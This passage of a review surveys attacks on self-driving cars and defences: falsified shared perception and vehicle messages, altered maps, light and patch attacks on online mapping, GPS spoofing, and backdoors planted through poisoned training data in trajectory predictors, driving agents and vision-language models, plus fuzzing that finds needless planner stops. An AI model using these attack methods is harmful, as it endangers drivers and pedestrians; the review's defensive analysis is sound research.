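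| MADE | Feature maps and detected objects | 6.8–7.5% | 5.5% |
| PoseGuard | Features around one object | 57.6–83.8% | 48.9–53.3% |

The older defences did about as well here as random alarms, which would detect 5 per cent of attacks. LUCIA averages differences over about 140,000 locations, but the attack changes only a tiny fraction of them. PoseGuard first selects objects that could affect the ego vehicle's plan. It then checks whether each object's position in the shared data differs from its position according to the ego vehicle's own sensors. If so, it compares the cars' features around that object.

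PoseGuard detected the attack in all 22 CARLA runs, but it relies mainly on the unusually strong signals that the attacker sends to outweigh honest cars. An attacker can adapt by sending signals of normal strength. In simulations of this, PoseGuard detected only 9 to 15 per cent of single-frame attacks, and the attack still succeeded in 42 to 68 per cent of cases.

False alarms could also be a practical problem. If a car checked one object ten times a second, a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would mean a false alarm every two seconds on average. PoseGuard's first two steps should reduce the number of false alarms by limiting how often the car runs the check, but the researchers did not specify what the car should do after an alarm.

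### False messages in simulated traffic

Cars can also exchange much simpler messages that report their own position, speed and heading, or warn of hazards. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (Gaber, Wahid and colleagues, 2026) describes a closed-loop simulation with 76 kinds of attack on such messages, in nine groups. Each run simulated an hour of traffic with 1,870 vehicles. In the attack runs, 374 sent false messages, and 150 of the others adjusted their speed according to the messages they received.

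Every group of attacks changed some vehicles' speed commands. False speed reports had the largest effect on safety, with 105 collisions compared with 66 in the run without attacks. In 17 of the 105, at least one vehicle was acting on a false message. The other groups had between 60 and 76 collisions. A run combining all nine had 66, the same as without attacks, but it had more near misses, with encounters with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds rising from 794 to 859.

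In one crash, a stationary vehicle reported a speed of 46 m/s. The vehicle behind began to accelerate and hit it two seconds later at 6.6 m/s. In another sequence, a stationary attacker reported that it was accelerating, and a second vehicle received the message and started to move. The second vehicle then truthfully reported its own movement, which prompted a third vehicle to accelerate. A filter at the third vehicle that rejected every false message would not have prevented this, because the message it reacted to was true.

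These collision counts can't serve as estimates of real risk. Gaber and colleagues used one traffic scenario with fixed random seeds, so differences of a few collisions may be due to chance. One vehicle in five was an attacker. The simulator's usual check for a safe following speed was off while a vehicle was acting on a message, so the vehicle behind the stationary attacker could accelerate into it. A real car's own sensors should detect a stationary vehicle directly ahead.

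### Authentication and independent checks

Message authentication uses a digital signature to prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it since. It keeps outsiders from posing as legitimate vehicles, but it can't show that the contents are true. In the attacks on collaborative perception, the attacking car belongs to the network and falsifies its data before signing it. Gaber and colleagues, whose simulation had no message security, also point out that authorised senders can send false data. Secure hardware could in principle prove that a car has processed its sensor data without falsifying it, but Zhang, Zhang and Mao consider the delay too long for real-time driving.

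The ego vehicle can instead compare what it receives with what its own sensors detect. In tests by Zhang, Jin and colleagues, CAD detected 70 to 78 per cent of false objects using only the ego vehicle's map, and 80 to 85 per cent when cars pooled their maps. It detected 24 to 29 per cent of missing objects using only the ego vehicle's map, and 38 to 43 per cent using pooled maps. These figures include ordinary perception errors as well as attacks, and many of the cases CAD missed were beyond the maps' range.

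The ego vehicle could simply trust its own sensors for any object they detect clearly. This should work well against the half-metre shifts, which target nearby, visible vehicles. It would not help with hidden objects, for which shared data are most useful. Zhang, Zhang and Mao also note that nobody has found a reliable way to decide when local sensing is good enough.

The rule also assumes that the ego vehicle's own data are sound, but the lidar attacks show that they may not be. In *All Vehicles Can Lie*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption and compare each frame with the one before. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between objects detected in successive frames was about 0.8 in normal driving and rarely exceeded 0.3 under attack. Their method splits the cars into two groups, checks each group's combined detections against the last reliable frame, and changes the groups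 until it identifies which cars cause the errors.

With five cars, the method identified every malicious one within about four frames on average and wrongly excluded at most 6 per cent of honest ones. It recovered 79 to 87 per cent of the detection accuracy lost to the attacks. With 20 cars, it needed up to 500 frames, or 50 seconds at ten frames a second. The attacks in these tests ruined detection across the whole scene. An attack that shifted one vehicle by half a metre would leave nearly all the boxes matching those in the previous frame, so this method would probably miss it.

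## Errors in the map and in the car's own position

A self-driving car's map affects both the forecast and the plan. Lanes limit the paths a predictor considers likely for other vehicles, and road edges limit where the planner may put the car. Suppose a slip road joins the car's lane from the right, but the map shows an unbroken road edge there. The predictor has no lane that would bring a van on the slip road into the car's path, so it may forecast that the van will stay clear. The planner keeps the car at the same speed because the map shows no merge ahead. Comparing the plan with the forecast would not reveal the mistake, since both depend on the same map.

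A stored high-definition map records lanes and road edges to within centimetres. Companies build it from sensor recordings and manual labelling, which is expensive. It goes out of date when roadworks change the lanes, as they did in Waymo's construction-zone cases. Online mapping instead uses a neural network to draw the nearby road from the car's current camera images, typically representing each lane line or road edge as 20 points. Some companies also merge the maps from many cars into a shared one, so one car's error could reach others.

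A stored map is useful only if the car's position on it is accurate, because a position error misplaces every lane relative to the car. An online map avoids this problem because the network builds it around the car, but anything that disturbs the cameras can change the map.

### Altering the map given to a predictor

A map can help a predictor resist adversarial trajectories, but only if the map is correct. In *Robustness of Trajectory Prediction Models Under Map-Based Attacks*, Zheng, Ying and colleagues (2023) considered an attacker who can alter the map through access to the server from which cars download it.

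They attacked four predictors on nuScenes. Trajectron++ and AgentFormer use the map as an image, while PGP and LaPred use points along each lane. The strongest attack changed each pixel by at most 3 per cent of its range, or moved each lane point by at most one metre. These are the errors for the best of ten forecasts:

| Predictor | Normal ADE | White-box ADE | Black-box ADE | Normal FDE | White-box FDE |
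|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 2.37 m | 4.43 m | 2.71 m | 5.36 m | 11.11 m |
| AgentFormer | 1.45 m | 2.59 m | 1.70 m | 2.86 m | 6.10 m |
| PGP | 0.94 m | 1.61 m | 1.26 m | 1.55 m | 3.58 m |
| LaPred | 1.22 m | 1.73 m | 1.41 m | 2.24 m | 3.91 m |

In one scene, the altered map made a predictor forecast the wrong direction for a car that was turning left. In another, a car that kept its lane appeared about to leave it.

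Zheng and colleagues argue that attackers may prefer this method to an adversarial trajectory because they don't have to drive dangerously themselves. But the attackers would have to break into a map server, which few people could do. The search also computes a separate alteration for each road user at each moment. An attacker would have to change a stored map before knowing which cars will be there, so a single lasting alteration would probably do less harm than the separate alterations reported in the table.

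Simple filters reduced the errors caused by the attack. For image maps, removing details smaller than three pixels across cut the average rise in error to less than 5 per cent. Smoothing the lane points was less effective. In a smaller set of scenes, it reduced PGP's ADE under attack from 1.35 to 1.12 metres, compared with 0.80 metres without an attack. Zheng and colleagues did not test the filters against an attacker who knew about them and could make larger, smoother changes.

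### Road edges that a model draws symmetrically

Most roads have roughly parallel edges, and online mapping models tend to draw them that way even where they diverge. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested two models on 100 asymmetric scenes from the nuScenes dataset, such as forks where one edge runs straight and the other curves into an exit. Without any interference, MapTR drew 31 of the scenes as symmetric and VectorMapNet drew 60.

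Fewer than a quarter of the training scenes were asymmetric. The network's estimate of one edge also influences its estimates of the others. This helps when a parked van hides part of a kerb, but if something hides the start of a turn, the network may fill the gap by copying the straight edge opposite.

An attacker can exploit this with a bright light or an adversarial patch at the roadside, near the point where the edges diverge. Lou and colleagues used both to make MapTR draw a turn as a straight edge, which closes off an exit on the map, or draw the turn too early, which can make the planner route the car over the real kerb. They then gave the maps of 100 asymmetric scenes to a conventional planner.

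| Measure | No attack | Light | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map accuracy when the attack straightens the turn | 47.1% | 40.2% | 41.9% |
| Scenes with an unreachable goal | 27% | 44% | 44% |
| Map accuracy when the attack moves the turn forward | 47.1% | 44.4% | 44.5% |
| Scenes with an unsafe planned trajectory | 10% | 27% | 21% |

An attacker can achieve part of the effect without knowing about the symmetry bias. When the researchers tried random positions for the light and kept the most effective, 34 per cent of scenes had an unreachable goal, meaning the planner found no trajectory to it, and 22 per cent had an unsafe trajectory, meaning one that crossed the real road edge.

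When the light made the turn appear too early, map accuracy fell by less than three percentage points, but unsafe plans almost tripled. One reason is that the accuracy score averages the error along each line, while an error in one short stretch can be enough to make a plan unsafe. Suppose the model draws a road edge with 20 points and places three of them, at a corner, 1.5 metres too far out. The average error is at most 3 × 1.5 / 20 = 0.225 metres, so the line would count as correct under a half-metre threshold. If the planner keeps the car half a metre inside the drawn edge, the car will go one metre over the real kerb at that corner.

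The planner also treats a road edge as a hard limit, so a single false line across an exit closes it completely. Map accuracy is an unreliable way to rank attacks. A general-purpose search for light positions reduced accuracy on road edges slightly more than the researchers' own method, to 45.9 per cent compared with 46.2, but caused fewer unsafe plans (21 per cent compared with 27).

The team tested eight places on closed roads with a real car's cameras. The light made the model draw the turn as a straight road in all eight places and the patch did so in seven, although the model had already drawn one of them straight without interference. Moving the turn forward was harder and worked in three places with the light and two with the patch. In another trial, a passing vehicle hid the start of the turn and caused the same error without an attack.

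The car did not rely on these false maps to drive, and the main planning tests used single frames. The interference weakens once the car has passed it, so a car that keeps redrawing its map might recover in time. Lou and colleagues also retrained MapTR on asymmetric scenes, which reduced the rate of unreachable goals under attack by up to 11 percentage points but the rate of unsafe trajectories by only 3.

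### Interference at two points and ordinary-looking changes

An attack with a single light can fail where both edges of the road bend, as at a curved exit, because a model that can't see one edge may reconstruct it from the other. *TwinIR* (Hu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) adds a second point of interference on that other edge and leaves the misleading straight edge visible. Across three mapping models, 51–55 per cent of scenes then had an unreachable goal, compared with 40–44 per cent for a single point. Unsafe trajectories rose from 25–27 per cent to 30–33 per cent.

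TwinIR uses near-infrared light, which people barely notice. It produced both kinds of map error on a test vehicle moving at 10 km/h or less, but the vehicle's cameras had no infrared-blocking filter. The attack should be much weaker against cameras that have one.

Mapping models can also fail in ordinary-looking scenes. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) searched for such failures in *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion*, using an image generator trained on real driving scenes. Their method, MIRAGE, converts real camera images into the generator's compressed representation and searches there for small changes that disrupt the map most. It keeps the road layout fixed and is steered towards changes such as shadows or a wet surface.

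Across 100 scenes, MIRAGE reduced the number of road edges MapTR detected from 8.1 to 3.4 per scene. In 52 per cent of scenes, the planned path then crossed an edge that MapTR had detected in the original images. When the goal was instead to add false edges, the planner stopped early or swerved in 33 per cent of scenes.

Wang and colleagues also report "unsafe" plans in 96 per cent of scenes, but they count any plan that scores worse than the original as unsafe. By that measure, even a patch that barely changed the number of detected edges made 87 per cent of plans unsafe. The 96 per cent figure therefore isn't comparable with the 27 per cent in the 2025 study.

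MIRAGE seems to worsen an existing weakness. In one group of 50 unaltered nuScenes samples, chosen because MapTR did especially badly on them, 28 per cent of plans went off the road. An attacker would still have to recreate the changes on a real road. In a small trial on a private road, the researchers chalked the rough outlines of two patterns. MapTR missed a lane divider in one case and added a false pedestrian crossing in the other.

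Filtering the images offers limited protection. A standard filter restored 81 per cent of the edges lost to pixel-level noise but only 36 per cent of those lost to MIRAGE. Lidar or radar could provide a better check, because shadows and surface patterns don't affect them in the same way.

### How a false position moves the car out of its lane

Even with a correct map and a sensible plan, a car can leave the road if its position estimate is wrong. Suppose the car is in the middle of its lane, but its positioning system places it one metre too far right. The controller steers left until the estimated position is in the middle, which puts the real car one metre left of the middle. If the car is 1.7 metres wide and the lane is 3.7 metres wide, the car's left side is now on the lane line.

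The error in the car's position also makes the forecast wrong, because the software works out which lane a van is in by adding the van's measured distance from the car to the car's own position. Every other vehicle therefore also appears one metre too far right, and while the error is growing, a van in the lane to the left seems to drift towards the car.

The sensors still measure the real gap to the van, so the car may avoid hitting it, but they may not keep the car on the road. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) explains that in this kind of system, perception detects obstacles, and only the position estimate shows whether the car has left its lane. The paper calculates that a sideways error of 0.9 metres is enough to take a car off a local road, and 2.4 metres is enough to put it in the oncoming lane. *SoK* adds that a false position can also corrupt the route.

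### Spoofing satellite positions

Civilian GPS signals carry no proof of where they came from, so an attacker can replace them with stronger false ones, which is called spoofing. Self-driving cars don't rely on GPS alone. They usually combine it with motion sensors and with lidar scans matched to a stored map, using a Kalman filter. For a position in one dimension, the filter updates its estimate like this:

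new estimate = old estimate + K × (measurement − old estimate)

K = P / (P + R)

P is the variance of the old estimate and R is the variance of the measurement, so K is larger when the old estimate is less certain. If P is 0.01 m² and R is 0.09 m², K is 0.1 and a GPS reading that is wrong by 50 centimetres moves the estimate by 5 centimetres. If P rises to 0.09 m², K is 0.5 and the same reading moves the estimate by 25 centimetres.

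Apollo receives five lidar positions between GPS readings, and these normally correct such a shift. As a safeguard, the filter also discards measurements that lie too far from its estimate. But once the estimate has moved far enough towards the false position, the filter discards the correct lidar readings as outliers. Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect.

Researchers searched for the strongest possible ten-second attack at many points in a real four-minute recording. In 76 per cent of cases, that attack shifted the car's estimated position by less than 0.9 metres, but in 14 per cent it caused a shift of more than two metres. The car was vulnerable when the estimates from the filter and the lidar matching both had unusually high uncertainty.

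An attacker can't predict these moments but can wait for one. The FusionRipper attack starts with a small false offset and increases it once the car begins to deviate. Given two minutes and the best settings for each of six recordings, it reached the off-road threshold in at least 97 per cent of attempts and the wrong-way threshold in at least 91.3 per cent. With settings chosen in advance, the average success rates were 84.2 and 80.7 per cent respectively. The researchers contacted 29 companies before publication. By January 2021, 17 were investigating and one was working on a fix, according to Synced (2021).

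The 2020 analysis found no strong link between the car's motion and the take-over effect, but *The Ghost Navigator* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that motion does matter. Timing the attack to acceleration or high-speed cruising raised the off-road success rate from FusionRipper's 59.5 per cent to 82 per cent, and the wrong-way rate from 45.5 to 73.5 per cent. The attacker also doesn't need to follow the target in another car. FusionRipper did much worse in these tests than in 2020, so its success evidently depends heavily on the test conditions.

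### Detecting a false position

Encrypted satellite signals would make spoofing much harder, but *GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN* (2025) describes them as a military defence. Civilian cars can instead compare satellite positions with data from their other sensors. Gradual spoofing is hard to detect this way because adding five centimetres of error per second keeps the change between readings within normal noise, even though the error reaches a metre after 20 seconds.

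Sabir, Pang and Ashraf (2026), in *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving*, track how the gap between the movement implied by satellite positions and the movement measured on board changes over time. Their method detected the two attacks in one dataset within four readings, but two attacks are too few to show how reliable it is. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) proposes checking manoeuvres as well as distances. A lane change in the satellite data would be suspicious if the cameras showed the car going straight.

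Cameras can also measure the car's position between the lane lines directly. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*, compare this with the position from the Kalman filter. Their system, LD³, adds up the differences over time:

S = max(0, previous S + |difference| − b)

The allowance b keeps ordinary noise from accumulating in S, and the system raises an alarm when S passes a threshold. With an allowance of 0.2 metres and a threshold of 1 metre, repeated differences of 0.1 metres never raise S, but differences of 0.6 metres add 0.4 metres each time and trigger the alarm at the third reading.

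The car then stops in its lane. While slowing, it gives less weight to the source with the larger deviation, in case the attacker has targeted the lane detector instead. LD³ detected all 562 FusionRipper attacks simulated on real recordings before the car would have touched a lane line, and it raised no false alarms. It also stopped a full-size test vehicle within its lane.

These tests left out places without lane markings, such as junctions, where LD³ doesn't work. The researchers considered this a small gap because only 15 of 1,813 FusionRipper attempts succeeded in such places. The gap may be larger for the *Ghost Navigator* attack, which targets cars as they pull away from a standstill or accelerate out of a turn. Cars often do both at junctions.

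Stopping in the lane is also risky. One of the motorway recordings has an average speed of 26.3 m/s. At LD³'s braking rate of 4 m/s², a car travelling at that speed would need about 86 metres to stop, and would then be standing in a motorway lane. An attacker who only wanted to stop the car would have succeeded. *GPS Attack Detection and Mitigation for Safe Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) instead uses camera and map data to correct the position after detecting an attack, and tests this in CARLA and on a public dataset. This correction could let the car keep driving if the camera data and the map are accurate.

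## Backdoors planted in training data

An attacker who can alter a predictor's training data can plant a backdoor, a hidden response that a chosen trigger sets off. For example, when a nearby car brakes in an unusual way, the predictor might forecast that a different car is about to turn. Without the trigger, the predictor behaves normally. The attacker does most of the work in advance, whereas satellite spoofing works only while the attacker is transmitting.

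An attacker who plants a backdoor creates a weakness in the model and knows in advance what will trigger it, whereas an attacker who uses an adversarial trajectory must search for a weakness the model already has.

### How a predictor learns the false response

The attacker chooses a manoeuvre that a real car can perform safely, puts it into some of the training scenes, and replaces the recorded future in those scenes with a false one. The developer trains a model on all the scenes, unaware that some were altered. Later, the attacker performs the manoeuvre near a car that runs the model.

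The model can keep its training error low by forecasting normally in most scenes and predicting the false future when the trigger is present. If hardly any of the developer's held-out test scenes contain the trigger, the average displacement error (ADE) looks normal.

A trigger manoeuvre works best when it is rare in ordinary traffic. Suppose an attacker pairs the manoeuvre with a false future in 5 of 100 training scenes. If it also occurs in one ordinary scene, five of its six appearances lead to the false future, and the model can learn to associate the two. If it occurs in 20 ordinary scenes, only five of 25 appearances do. The model is then more likely to forecast normally when the trigger appears, and the conflicting examples may also worsen its ordinary forecasts.

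### The 2023 studies of trajectory predictors

In *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors* (2023), Messaoud, Grosse and colleagues compared several kinds of trigger. They trained the predictor Autobot on nuScenes and altered between 5 and 30 per cent of the scenes in most tests. In the altered scenes, the false future was a car braking or turning right. Autobot trained on clean data had an average displacement error (ADE) of 3.5 metres when it made a single forecast.

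The position of a nearby car was a poor trigger, because ordinary traffic often puts cars in the same place. With 10 per cent of scenes altered, the forecasts averaged at least 5.6 metres from the false future. Braking at a random position was no better. Even with 30 per cent altered, the forecasts were 4.1 metres from the false future, and the error in ordinary scenes rose above 5 metres, which a developer would notice. Two cars moving in step were an effective trigger, but an attacker would have to coordinate them in traffic.

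The most practical trigger was one car braking in a set position. With only 5 per cent of training scenes altered, Autobot's forecasts matched the false future about as closely as they matched real futures in ordinary scenes. When the trigger was meant to produce a forecast of braking, the average distance between the forecast and the target car's real path rose from 3.5 to 6.7 metres. When it was meant to produce a false right turn, the distance rose to 4.6 metres. Without the trigger, the error rose by less than a metre.

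The trigger car can be behind the car whose forecast changes, where it should have little influence. An attacker could therefore make the ego vehicle misjudge an uninvolved third driver. Messaoud and colleagues also suggest that best-of-several scoring could help hide a backdoor, because it counts only the forecast closest to the car's actual path.

An inspector might still notice a training scene in which a car brakes for no reason. Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli (2023), in *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction*, tried to avoid such conspicuous scenes. As a trigger, they computed an unusual but drivable approach for the car nearest the ego vehicle, and they paired it with a false future, such as a turn towards the ego vehicle. They kept the trigger out of the training data. In selected training scenes, they bent the lanes and moved the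 recorded paths to match, so that each car still appeared to follow its road. They chose the bends so that training on these scenes would move the model's parameters in nearly the same direction as training on the trigger.

The attacker in this study has the training data but doesn't know which model the developer will use, and so designs the poisoned scenes with a substitute. With 5 per cent of scenes altered, the results included these:

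| Predictor | Dataset | ADE, clean training | ADE, poisoned, no trigger | ADE, poisoned, with trigger | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiVT | Argoverse | 0.66 m | 0.75 m | 3.67 m | 91% |
| TNT | Argoverse | 0.95 m | 1.14 m | 3.61 m | 91% |
| LaneGCN | Argoverse | 0.71 m | 1.12 m | 2.92 m | 89% |
| mmTransformer | Argoverse | 0.70 m | 1.49 m | 3.05 m | 80% |
| LaPred | nuScenes | 1.22 m | 1.47 m | 2.98 m | 77% |
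| PGP | nuScenes | 0.94 m | 1.06 m | 2.67 m | 74% |

An attack counted as successful if the poisoned model's error exceeded the clean model's by more than a metre. The study did not connect the predictors to a planner.

Pourkeshavarz and colleagues call the attack unnoticeable. That is fair for HiVT and PGP, but mmTransformer's ordinary error more than doubled, and a developer who compared it with published results would suspect a problem. The paper also reports the same success rates, to two decimal places, for raising the number of attacking cars from one to four as for raising the poisoned share of the training data from 5 to 50 per cent. Separate experiments on four models are unlikely to produce identical figures throughout, so at least one set is probably a mistake.

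### Backdoors in learned planners

Later researchers moved from forecasts to planners, where a backdoor can directly change what the car does. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025) provides closed-loop evidence of this. The driving agents learned by offline reinforcement learning, which uses a fixed set of recordings with a reward attached to each action. The researchers altered 10 per cent of the data so that a pattern of movement by two other cars would make the agent turn sharply left or brake. The MetaDrive simulator gave the agents a processed description of the traffic instead of raw camera or lidar data.

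In one set of tests, the trigger was two cars overtaking the agent at once. With the trigger, the poisoned agent failed to reach its destination in every run, on easy, medium and hard roads. Without it, the agent failed in 0, 15 and 33 per cent of runs, compared with 0, 23 and 18 per cent for a clean agent. On hard roads, the attack did not work against an agent that simply imitated the recorded driving, which failed in 31 per cent of runs with the trigger and 35 per cent without it.

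At first, a single overtaking car also set off the backdoor, which could have exposed it in routine testing. Chen and colleagues added scenes that paired similar manoeuvres with normal responses, which cut failures in such scenes from 100 per cent to 11 per cent or less.

A planner can also inherit a backdoor from a model that supplies its forecasts. In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) attacked VaViM, a video model that predicts the next camera frames for the planner VaVAM. They inserted an oncoming delivery rider with a yellow helmet into the first four frames of some nuScenes clips, but not the next four. The video model learned to predict that such riders disappear. With 5 per cent of clips altered, the model erased the rider from its predicted frames and the planner drove on in 86 per cent of tests with the trigger, compared with 12.5 per cent after clean training. With 2.5 per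 cent altered, the figure was 70 per cent.

The planner's own training data were clean, so checking them would not have revealed the backdoor. But the tests were open-loop and used digitally inserted riders. Similar objects also triggered the backdoor. A rider in blue caused the same failure in 25 per cent of tests, and a yellow bicycle did so in 31 per cent.

Some experimental driving systems use vision-language models, which give text answers to questions about images. In *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*, Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024) trained such models to give dangerous advice when an everyday object appeared. The model LLaVA-1.5 recommended sudden acceleration for 92 of 100 real photographs of people with balloons.

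Two later studies are less convincing as threats on the road. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving*, used faint reflections to make a model add irrelevant text before its answer, which would delay a decision. With LLaMA-Adapter and reflections of cars or bicycles, the success rate was below 3 per cent when they poisoned 5 per cent of the images, and between 61 and 71 per cent when they poisoned 20 per cent. In one test the average answer grew from 177 words to 229, but a model that normally writes 177 words is already too slow for emergency braking.

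*Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor triggered by graffiti combined with a question in a different language, such as Chinese instead of English. On the smaller of two models, the combination succeeded in 87 per cent of cases on average, the language change alone in 85 per cent and the graffiti alone in 30 per cent. A passer-by could paint the graffiti but doesn't choose the language in which a car's software prompts its model. The study scored the models' text answers rather than driving.

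### Who could alter the data

*Testing autonomous vehicles and AI*, a March 2024 review, found no known incidents of poisoning against self-driving cars. In the experiments, the attacker has access that few people have, and each way of getting that access has limits.

Public datasets that accept contributions from anyone are the most open route for planting a backdoor. *Manipulating Neural Path Planners via Slight Perturbations* (2024) points out that many robotics datasets accept such contributions. In *!Imperio, smolVLA* (2026), a small number of altered recordings taught a robot arm to make a fixed movement when its instruction contained a nonsense word. The main driving datasets are harder to tamper with because companies recorded them. An outsider would have to alter the official copy or persuade developers to use a modified one. Poisoning five per cent of the nuScenes training set used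 for Autobot would involve about 1,600 scenes.

Outside labelling gives more people access to the training data. Chen and colleagues note that nuScenes credits the labelling company Scale AI, and that the driving dataset BDD100K used workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Labellers mark where each vehicle is, so a dishonest labeller could falsify a vehicle's future positions. A single worker would probably see too few scenes to plant a backdoor, so a compromised labelling company is the more serious concern. Even a company might not be able to carry out the attack on driving agents, because that attack also changes recorded actions and rewards.

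With fleet data, an attacker could stage the trigger and the false future in front of cars that collect recordings. The recordings would be genuine, but poisoning 5 per cent of a million scenes would take 50,000 of them. The studies vary the poisoned share within datasets of fixed size, so they don't show whether a few thousand scenes would still be enough in a much larger collection.

Some proposed systems use federated learning, in which each car trains on its own data and sends the developer only changes to the model. *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes a backdoor for trajectory prediction in such a system. The developer never receives the cars' recordings, so it can't inspect them for false future trajectories.

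An outsider can probably plant a backdoor most easily by publishing a pretrained model for others to reuse, because the outsider then controls the whole training process. Ni and colleagues assume this scenario. Control over training can also reduce the amount of poisoned data needed. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) reports a backdoor with only 1 per cent poisoned data in models that turn images and instructions into actions, but its method also changes how the model trains.

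### Inspecting data and keeping records

An automatic check can look for predicted paths that leave the road. In the Autobot study, the share of such paths rose from 5 to 9 per cent when a tenth of the scenes contained a false right turn. False braking caused no increase, because a braking car stays in its lane.

Messaoud and colleagues also grouped similar futures so that people could inspect a few from each group. With 5 per cent of 9,041 scenes altered, an inspector needed to look at fewer than 200 to have a 99 per cent chance of seeing at least one false future. Picking 90 scenes at random would give the same chance, since 0.95⁹⁰ is just under 0.01, so this result does not show that grouping reduces the number of scenes to inspect. Recognising a false future is harder than coming across one, because one braking car looks ordinary. Grouping may help with this by putting many suspiciously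 similar examples side by side.

Provenance records would help find tampering that inspection misses. A developer would keep the original recordings and maps, note who made each later change, and store a cryptographic fingerprint of every file. Comparing the training data with the originals would reveal a falsified future trajectory or a bent lane, however natural it looked. None of these studies tested such records, and the records can't expose a scene that an attacker staged with real cars.

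### Removing or finding a backdoor

Researchers have tried several defences during and after training:

| Defence | Model and response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Limit each example's influence and add noise | HiVT, false forecast | Success falls from 91% to 89% |
| Limit each example's influence and add noise | Driving agent, left turn or braking | Failures stay at 100% |
| Smooth trajectories before training | Driving agent, braking | Failures fall from 100% to 21–31% |
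| Smooth trajectories before training | Driving agent, left turn | Failures stay at 100% |
| Hide other cars at random during training | Autobot, 10% of scenes altered | Forecasts 7.5 m from the false future, compared with about 8.5 m for a clean model |
| Retrain on 3,000 clean images | LLaVA-1.5, braking or acceleration | Success falls to near zero |

Limiting each training example's influence is a defense that relies on poisoned examples pulling the model in unusual directions. Both research teams that tried it concluded that their poisoned examples did not do this.

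Hiding cars at random looks like a more promising defence than Messaoud and colleagues suggest. When they altered 10 per cent of the training scenes, it removed most of the backdoor's effect with little loss of ordinary accuracy. They concluded that it doesn't remove the threat, because the model still learned the backdoor when they altered 30 per cent, but few attackers could alter that much.

Retraining worked best. Ni and colleagues object that it takes almost as much effort as adapting a clean model, which may be too much for companies that rely on outside models. Yet 3,000 images is not many for a company that operates its own cars. A developer who adapts a borrowed model to its own data may even weaken a backdoor without knowing it is there. But retraining has to change the part of the system that contains the backdoor. In *BadDreamer*, the backdoor survived when the planner was trained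 on clean data while the poisoned video model stayed fixed. *Manipulating Neural Path Planners via Slight Perturbations* also reports that a common repair technique failed to remove backdoors from its path planners.

A developer can also search a finished model for triggers, usually by looking for one small change that makes many different inputs produce the same wrong output. This works better for a fixed mark on an image than for a manoeuvre by two cars over several seconds, and Chen and colleagues judged existing tools of this type unsuitable for their attack. Developers could instead simulate many unusual manoeuvres and objects and look for abrupt changes in the forecast or plan. They might not need to find the exact trigger, since a yellow bicycle also set off the yellow-helmet backdoor. This search becomes much harder if the attacker trains on near misses of the trigger, as Chen and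 colleagues did.

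## Traffic situations that defeat the planner

A planner can make a bad decision even when its training data are clean and it has the exact position of everything around the car. An attacker might stop the car by leaving boxes beside the road if the planner is too cautious, or cause a crash by cutting in front of the car if the planner isn't cautious enough.

### How PlanFuzz finds needless stops

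In *Too Afraid to Drive* (2022), Wan, Shen and colleagues studied planners that stop or give up a manoeuvre for no good reason. Their tool, PlanFuzz, is a fuzzer, a program that feeds software many varied inputs to find one that makes it fail. They assume the attacker can only add ordinary things to the scene, such as boxes, parked bicycles, pedestrians or other cars.

A needless stop is harder for a fuzzer to recognise than a crash, because stopping is often the right decision. PlanFuzz therefore relies on rules called planning invariants. Each rule specifies a driving situation, the conditions that any added objects must meet, and the decision that should then stay the same. When the ego vehicle is following a lane, for example, it should keep driving if:

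- every stationary object is completely off the road;
- every other vehicle is following behind or keeping to another lane;
- every pedestrian is off the road and not heading towards it.

The researchers wrote eight rules, which also cover lane changes, junctions and parking. PlanFuzz places objects at random and then moves any that break the conditions. The resulting scenes should be harmless, so if the planner stops in one, it has violated the rule.

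Random placement alone is slow, so PlanFuzz also measures how close the planner is to a violation. A flaw in Apollo 5.0 shows how this works. To decide whether a lane is wide enough, Apollo starts with the lane's edges and moves them inwards where necessary to stay 0.4 metres from any stationary object. If the remaining width is less than the car's 2.11 metres, Apollo treats the lane as blocked. For a narrow urban lane of 2.7 metres with a box on each side, the calculation gives these results:

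| Distance from each box to the lane | Width left for the car | Width to spare | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m | 2.7 m | 0.59 m | Drive |
| 0.3 m | 2.5 m | 0.39 m | Drive |
| 0.2 m | 2.3 m | 0.19 m | Drive |
| 0.1 m | 2.1 m | −0.01 m | Stop |

The lane is empty in every row. In the last case, a car on a single-lane road would stop permanently because the boxes don't move.

PlanFuzz uses the comparisons inside the planner's code to measure how close a scene is to a violation. When the boxes move from 0.3 to 0.2 metres away, the planner's decision stays the same, but the comparison shows that the width to spare has halved. The full measure combines many such comparisons, each with a weight that depends on how many steps it is from the command to stop. An evolutionary search then keeps the scenes closest to a violation, varies and recombines them, and repeats the process.

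### Nine vulnerabilities in Apollo and Autoware

Wan and colleagues tested Apollo 3.0 and 5.0 and an older version of Autoware, Autoware.AI 1.14. They gave the planners the exact position and size of every object, so detection errors could not have caused the failures. PlanFuzz found nine vulnerabilities:

| System | Situation | Harmless addition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Following a lane | Objects beside the lane | Permanent stop |
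| Apollo | Changing lanes | A car following behind | No lane change |
| Apollo | Passing a stationary vehicle | Another vehicle or object in front of it | Permanent stop |
| Apollo | Passing a stationary vehicle | Objects off the road | Permanent stop |
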